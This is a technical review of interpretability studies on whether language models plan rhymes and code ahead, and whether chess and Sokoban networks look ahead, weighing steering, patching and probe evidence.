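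Tests of agreement in other languages gave mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for Spanish nouns, and interventions on them had little effect on the choice between *el* and *la*. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that depends on the noun, like *loaf* in "a loaf of bread". They took ten sentences and replaced the features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match in 20 to 52.2 percent of cases, generally more often in larger models. About half of this effect remained when they froze the other features, so the direct route accounts for much more of the influence here than it did for *an*. Ten sentences are too few to show how general the effect is.

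### Do the words in the middle of a line change?

To test whether Claude prepares for a rhyme in the words leading up to it, Lindsey and colleagues traced which features led it to write *like* in "like a starving rabbit". The features for *rabbit* were active at the line break, and they promoted features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a".

They also injected features for *green*, which they had found in a different poem. Injecting them at the line break changed the last word, but injecting them at the other tokens they tried had no effect. In the experiment on 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected either *rabbit* or *green*. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With *green* injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

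*Green* doesn't rhyme with *light*, so a change in the stored rhyme sound can't produce this ending. The injected features must carry information about a word or its meaning. The poems vary in how well the earlier words lead up to the ending. *Verdant* clearly leads to *green*, but in another poem the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. Lindsey and colleagues present such lines as examples and do not measure how strongly the middle words favour the ending. If we count each of the 25 poems once, the 70 percent success rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 84 percent.

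The explanation of how *rabbit* leads to *like* is less secure than the evidence that the lines changed. It comes from a replacement model that substitutes a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude's MLPs. The replacement doesn't match Claude exactly, so the researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns and hold them fixed, so they can't use the replacement to explain why a later word attends to the line break. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. But they ran the interventions on Claude itself, so the new lines don't depend on the replacement being accurate.

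"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme and counted how many tokens each steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steered lines diverged earlier than randomly sampled ones. In the two smallest models, steering had no more effect than sampling. The comparison with sampling controls for ordinary variation, but strong steering could also disrupt the early words without fitting them to the new rhyme.

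Maar and colleagues found evidence of a more specific effect in Gemma2 9B. They examined four couplets in which steering changed which words were more likely partway through the second line. After "And stood for years, enduring", the more likely continuation was "every trick" normally but "sun and rain" when the model was steered towards *-ain*. The researchers then removed the steering and copied in only the steered outputs of two attention heads. This recovered between 59 and 93 percent of the shift towards the steered words. Both heads attend to the end of the first line, so information from there evidently influences *sun* as well as *rain*.

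In two models from different developers, the influence seems to come mainly in the last few words of the line. The two heads attended to the first line throughout, but made a large difference only at certain positions, usually near the end. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar process in Qwen3. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, other features become active and make it attend back to the first line for the rhyme. Boosting those features early in the line made models above 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens early, and suppressing them cut the rhyming rate to below 20 percent.

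### Do the new words lead to the new rhyme?

Maar and colleagues came closest to running all four steps. They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with *night*, and had each model write 1,000 second lines per family. When they removed the first line and the last word, every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than the average rate for the other nine families. They then repeated the test on lines that the model had written while steered towards a different family. These lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

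For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Someone who saw only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" would have a good chance of guessing *light*.

Hanna and Ameisen reached the opposite result with Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Next they removed the last word from the original and steered second lines, kept the first line in place, and had the model supply the missing word with steering either on or off. The figures in the table are approximate, and the first two are for the larger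 models.

| Words before the last one | Steering | Rhyme they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | On | New | 40 percent |
| Written under steering | On | New | 40 percent |
| Original | Off | Original | Nearly 100 percent |
| Written under steering | Off | Original | 60 percent |

The words written under steering did not help the model reach the new rhyme. The drop from nearly 100 to 60 percent is an unfair measure of whether they hindered the old one, because the first score had to be close to 100 percent. Hanna and Ameisen had kept only couplets that rhymed, and the program always picked the most probable token, so the model repeated its earlier rhyme when given its own original words. It is more informative that the model so often returned to the original rhyme after words written for a different one.

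They did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the word appeared. For example, the feature for *night* was active before "in the night". When they boosted such features in the openings of children's stories, the model sometimes built a phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 percent of outputs made sense, contained the word and had text adapted to it.

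### Improvised rhymes and planned code

Nainani and colleagues gave Claude's carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the features they examined met their criteria for planning at any word of the line. The features for *habit* affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them earlier did not change the words in between. The model seems to have combined the rhyme sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab" only when it reached the last word. This is good evidence of improvisation, but it comes from a single couplet.

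Nainani and colleagues did find planning in some of the programming tasks. In one, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Its solution began with the name of the list, *digits*, followed by a command to sort it. A feature for *sort* was active before the model wrote *digits*. When they suppressed that feature, the model began with a different variable, never sorted the list, and failed the task. The model apparently wrote *digits* because it was going to sort the list, which is backward planning over a very short distance.

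Another of their examples can't be a plan. The model wrote a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on) that contains a 2, and the earliest feature that met the criteria for this 2 was at the word *find* in the instructions. The prompt has not yet mentioned tetrahedral numbers at that point, so the activation can't contain anything about the formula. Subtracting a large multiple of the feature may have changed how the model read the rest of the instruction. Researchers can rule out such cases by checking that the cue comes before the supposed plan.

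The criteria also require the next token to change, and that change alone may remove the later token. In a third task, suppressing a feature for *1* made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma, which left no place for the sorting rule containing the *1*. To show that the feature influences the later token independently of the next token, the experimenter would have to supply the comma and see whether the *1* still disappears.

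Nainani and colleagues may have missed plans as well. They began with features that help predict the next token, so they would overlook a plan that affects only later words. Their features also described only the output of MLPs, and their autoencoders were trained on the base model, before instruction tuning.

The base model solved all 11 of the tasks that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that it had planned. If the six failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would fall among the planned ones about 1.3 percent of the time. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model can already do. The planned tasks may also have been harder. Comparing planned and improvised tasks of equal difficulty would test this.

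### Why the conclusions conflict

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets, even at 14 billion parameters. Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The table compares the experiments on couplets.

| Group | What they changed, and where | What they measured before the last word | Comparison |
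|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for a word, at the line break | Example lines | The same features at other tokens |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for a sound, at the end of the first line | Whether the new words help a steered model reach the new rhyme | The original words |
| Maar and colleagues | The average difference between two rhyme families, at one token | Whether the words alone lead to the intended rhyme | The other rhyme families |
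| Nainani and colleagues | Features for the later word, at any earlier token | Whether any word changes | The unchanged line |

The groups' different definitions explain some of the conflict, but the two results on whether the new words lead to the new rhyme still contradict each other.

One possible reason is that Hanna and Ameisen's test is less sensitive. Suppose the steered words raise the chance of the new rhyme from 4 to 12 percent when the reader sees nothing else, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. If steering and the middle words each multiplied the odds separately, a steered model that reached the new rhyme 40 percent of the time after the steered words would reach it only 17 percent of the time after the original ones. Hanna and Ameisen would have noticed such a gap. But their 40 percent is a share of couplets, and the program always picked the most likely word. If steering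 made the new rhyme by far the most likely word in some couplets and left it far less likely than the top word in the rest, the middle words could raise its chance a little in every couplet without changing which word was picked.

The location of the intervention also matters. Maar and colleagues chose the layer and token where steering worked best, usually an early layer at the last word of the first line. As the patching experiments showed, intervening there is almost the same as editing the prompt. The model then writes as if the first line had ended in *night*, and anything that *night* suggests, including its meaning, can affect the middle words. Hanna and Ameisen's features stood for vowels and consonants, so they probably carried much less meaning.

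In newer experiments, Ma and Rui compared the same two positions using both steering and patching, but they counted only final rhymes, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Could a shared topic raise the score?

Suppose a first line ends "beside a wooden boat". A model that doesn't use rhyme until the final word might still continue with "and waited for the tide to make it", because the topic is boats. Someone who saw only those words might well guess *float*, which happens to rhyme with *boat*. The line would then count towards Maar and colleagues' evidence for backward planning, although the model had only stayed on topic. Their baseline does not remove this effect, because the lines from other rhyme families also differ in topic.

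Steering partly controls for topic. The rest of the first line stays the same, so its topic can't explain why the second line now leads to a different rhyme. However, the steering vector is an average over lines that end in words like *night*, *light* and *bright*, and many of those lines will be about darkness or light. "Bathed in a golden light" fits that topic as well as the rhyme. Maar and colleagues rebalanced the training lines for some families so that no single word dominated, but lines can still share a topic even when every word appears equally often.

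Topic could explain part of the result for Claude too. A carrot suggests a rabbit, so the *rabbit* features might represent a subject to write about. Suppressing them would then change the subject, and the model would pick a fitting rhyme, such as *habit*, at the end of the line. One of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues produced by injecting *rabbit* ends in *hare*, as we would expect if the features carry an idea as well as a word. But features for *habit* were also active at the line break, although a carrot does not suggest a habit. According to the replacement model, features for the rhyme sound had activated both the *rabbit* and *habit* features. This is the best evidence that Claude was representing candidate rhymes and not just a topic.

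The prose control suggested for probes, which keeps the first line but doesn't ask for a rhyme, would also work here. If the prose leads to words ending in *-ight* as often as the couplets do, topic is enough to explain the regeneration score. If the couplets lead to them more often, the difference would come from the rhyming task. Repeating the comparison with steering on would show how much topic information the vector carries.

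Researchers could also compare the planned word with one that fits the topic but doesn't rhyme. Steering towards *-ight* should raise the probability of *light* relative to *glow*. If both probabilities rise by the same factor, the steering has changed the topic but not the rhyme.

Repeating the regeneration test with the last two, three and four words removed would show where in the line the preparation begins. If "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to *light* but "Soaring above bathed in" does not, the preparation covers only a word or two. The findings on attention suggest that it will usually begin near the end of the line.

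### An experiment that could decide

The simplest first step would be to run both groups' tests on the same lines. Researchers could steer Qwen3-14B once with each method, then score both sets of lines with and without the first line. If the lines from one method pass both tests and those from the other fail both, the groups disagree because they steered differently. If both sets pass one test and fail the other, the disagreement comes from the scoring.

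A decisive test of planning would change only the planned word, keeping the first line, the rhyme sound, the topic and the opening of the second line the same. The couplet about *fright* allows this. After "and hoped that dawn would", a model planning to end the line with *night* should be more likely to write *end* next, as in "end the night", while a model planning to end with *light* should be more likely to write *bring*. Both lines are about dawn and rhyme with *fright*.

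The experimenter could change the plan using the matched donors proposed for patching, in which the same first line follows a different earlier couplet. They would patch in the line-break activations from a donor that usually ends on *light*, supply the words "and hoped that dawn would", and record the probabilities of *end* and *bring* as the next word.

| What the line break holds | *Bring* rather than *end* | Last word after the experimenter supplies "end the" |
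|---|---|---|
| Only the sound | No change | No change |
| The sound and the topic | No change | No change |
| A plan for *light*, used only at the end | No change | More *light* |
| A plan for *light* that shapes the line | More *bring* | Probably more *light* |

The last column tests whether the plan also has an effect independent of the words in between, as the test of forward planning requires. Two controls would still be necessary. The first is a patch from a donor that also ends on *night*, which should leave *end* and *bring* unchanged. The second is to block the direct route from the patched features to the score of *bring*, as Hanna and Ameisen did with *an*. This would show whether the two words are merely similar.

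The experiment needs many pairs of this kind. If the patch raises the probability of the matching verb by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points across couplets, about 50 couplets would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Finding 50 such pairs would take more work than running the test, because the two endings must share a sound and a topic but require different words before them.

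## Using games as a check on the methods

Matched couplets are hard to find because nobody can compute which words a line must contain to reach a given ending. In a board game, however, a program can list every legal move, find the best reply to each, and work out which later moves a winning sequence requires. Researchers then know what a plan would contain before they look for it in the activations. They also know which alternatives a good player should consider, so they can test their methods more strictly than they can with text.

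### Chess positions that a weak player gets wrong

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong open chess program. Leela normally searches through many continuations, but the researchers removed the search and kept only the network that proposes moves. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It processes the board once and gives every legal move a probability. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

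The puzzles came from the website Lichess, which supplies the best continuation for each. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4.

A network could guess many winning moves from the look of the position. The researchers therefore dropped any puzzle in which a much weaker network gave one of the winning side's moves more than 10 percent probability. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 percent. This left about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles.

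The researchers also used the weak network to choose the donor positions for patching. They made small changes to each board, such as removing a pawn, and kept those that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but had little effect on the weak network's output. This focuses the experiment on information that Leela uses to choose its move but the weak network largely does not.

### Three tests of the third move

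In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average. A drop that large would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55.

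They then investigated how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often attends from the first move's landing square to the third move's. Setting that single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

Other heads attend along the paths of a particular type of piece, such as a knight. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the piece making that move. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

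Finally, they trained a probe to find the square where the third move lands, given the square where the first move lands. The probe was right 92 percent of the time on Leela, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy.

### Look-ahead or a stored pattern

The untrained copy shows that the probe does not solve the puzzles by itself, and the weak network rules out patterns simple enough for a tiny network to learn. A larger network could still have stored patterns that span several moves. For example, it might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. Recognising this pattern requires information from h4, so patching h4 or cutting the link from it would impair the network's play, and a probe could find h4. All three results could therefore appear in a network that never works through the moves in order.

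The effects also depend on the kind of puzzle, and were much weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The reply lands on the same square in 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent before filtering. Jenner and colleagues also found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, although a player working through the line would have to consider it. They suggest that weakening the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse, in which case patching could not detect the reply even if Leela represented it.

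Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes for the seventh move did poorly, but better than probes on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 seemed to respond to two moves to one square followed by a move elsewhere, whether this sequence came at the start of the line or later. A mechanism that works at several depths looks more like a reusable procedure than a set of stored positions. But the head mattered more when checkmate was near, and the network relied on other heads for other kinds of puzzles. Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

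### Does Leela compare two lines?

Cruz tested whether Leela compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not do. Cruz used puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if Leela compared the two lines.

But the probabilities have to add up to 1, which could produce this result without any comparison. Suppose two moves have 49 percent each, and a patch lowers only the second move's score by 1. The first move rises to 71 percent although its own score has not changed. A stricter test would measure whether the first move's score rises relative to that of an unrelated move.

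Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the MLPs and attention of a newer Leela network into sparse features. For each position, they took the 100 features with the most influence on each of the top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7 percent on average. When Leela clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67 percent, and features for the other move by 1.8 percent.

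Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. Leela does seem to assess the moves largely separately, partly because it is designed to compute each move's score from that move's own squares. But if features for one move barely affect features for the other, there is little evidence that Leela compares the moves before it computes the final probabilities.

Known rules also let the researchers predict the result of an intervention. In one position, a queen could give checkmate on h7 because Black's rook did not defend that square. The researchers took a feature for squares the rook defends and copied its activation from g7 to h7. The probability of the mating move fell from 29 to 9 percent, as it should if Leela's choice of move depends on whether the rook defends h7. A learned rule about undefended squares would produce the same fall, however, so the result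 shows that Leela is sensitive to a consequence one move ahead, but not that it searches.

### A winning line that Leela does not play

Leela can pass the look-ahead tests and still not play the winning move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer through Leela's move-selecting output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. An earlier layer could sometimes rank the right move first by luck, but in 63 percent of these puzzles the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step.

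The three tests gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones. Probes found the third move up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention link lowered the winning move's log odds again. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play, because the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela played the winning move in 72 percent of the failed puzzles. In a set of 10,000 general puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved without it.

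Leela is not directly trained to be this cautious. It is trained to match the share of visits that a search gives each move, and on the puzzles it failed, the search gave the winning move 93 percent of visits on average. Jenner and colleagues could not have found such cases, because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved. Researchers who keep only couplets that rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen did, could likewise miss plans that the model represents but does not carry out.

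A patch can also have a large effect that does not depend on the concept being tested. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how a different chess transformer represents pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. A probe detected pins much better than several baselines, and shifting activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of the position. But a direction for a broader concept, a king lined up with a long-range piece, had a larger effect at the same strength, and the recommended move rarely changed. The broader direction was a much harder control to beat than a random direction would have been.

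### An agent that revises its route

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards, without a built-in simulator of the game. Its recurrent network processes the board in three internal steps, called ticks, before each move. The researchers count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

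Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In selected examples, these routes grew from both ends, and the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

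To measure such changes, the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 episodes, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved during this time, although nothing on the board had changed. This is good evidence that the network revises its route, but weaker evidence of evaluation, because a network that passes information between neighbouring squares may need time to recognise a long route.

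Extra time also helps the agent solve more levels. Bush and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints from training and found that this benefit grew as the routes became easier to decode. But both tend to rise during training, so this could be another nonsense correlation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time for more computation before it commits itself. They could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead.

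### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues also built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

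| Intervention | Vectors from trained probes | Vectors from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's own route | 90 to 99 percent | 28 to 34 percent |
| Change a box's route | 56 to 81 percent | 4 to 32 percent |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random vectors had about the same length, so disturbance alone does not explain the results. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. But they kept the "never" vectors on the short route throughout. An agent that merely avoids those squares and reacts to what remains might also end up on the long route. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the representations guide behaviour than that the agent follows a complete inserted plan.

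### Reading the procedure from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by examining the weights of such an agent. They found channels that directly represent a direction of future movement, with one number per square in each channel. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the action the researchers intended in 53 percent of trials, compared with 21 percent for probe vectors. They say the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

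The weights extend a route square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another can replace it. This provides a mechanism for the revisions that Bush and colleagues saw in examples.

When two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and when they removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence of a choice between alternatives than the chess results, because it identifies the connections responsible for the choice. But the agent does not seem to calculate the length of each route. It tends to choose the shorter one because that route connects to the target first.

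Taufeeque and colleagues used the same account of the weights to help the agent handle longer routes. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Memorised layouts would not explain that success, though one level is not enough to establish how reliably the method works.

### What carries over to text

Several of these designs have a counterpart for couplets, but each loses something.

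| Design in games | Version for couplets | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop puzzles that a weak network solves | Drop couplets whose last word a small language model predicts | The small model can't also serve as a fair baseline |
| Alter the board in ways that affect only the strong network | Edit the first line so that only the large model changes its ending | The edit may also change the topic |
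| Give the network extra ticks | Add filler tokens before the second line | The filler changes the prompt |
| Mark the start of a longer route and see whether the agent completes it | Steer towards a last word and see whether the line leads to it | No program can say which words in between are necessary |

The main thing missing outside games is a solver that can list the good options. A rhyming dictionary can list words that rhyme with *fright*, but not the good lines that end in those words. A researcher who finds no trace of *sight* in the activations can't tell whether the model overlooked a good option or whether *sight* wouldn't have made a good line. Programming tasks help only partly, because tests can check a finished program but can't list the other programs that would pass. The method of Nainani and colleagues starts from tokens in the model's output, so it will usually miss an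 option that the model considered and rejected.

These networks were also trained differently from most language models. Leela learned to imitate the results of a search, and the Sokoban agent earned rewards for solving puzzles that a careless move can make unsolvable. Both kinds of training favour looking ahead more directly than predicting the next word of human text does. Finding look-ahead in these networks shows that the methods can detect it, but is only weak evidence of how often language models plan. Language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers are more like these networks, but they can write out their intermediate steps, so planning in their activations may be less necessary.
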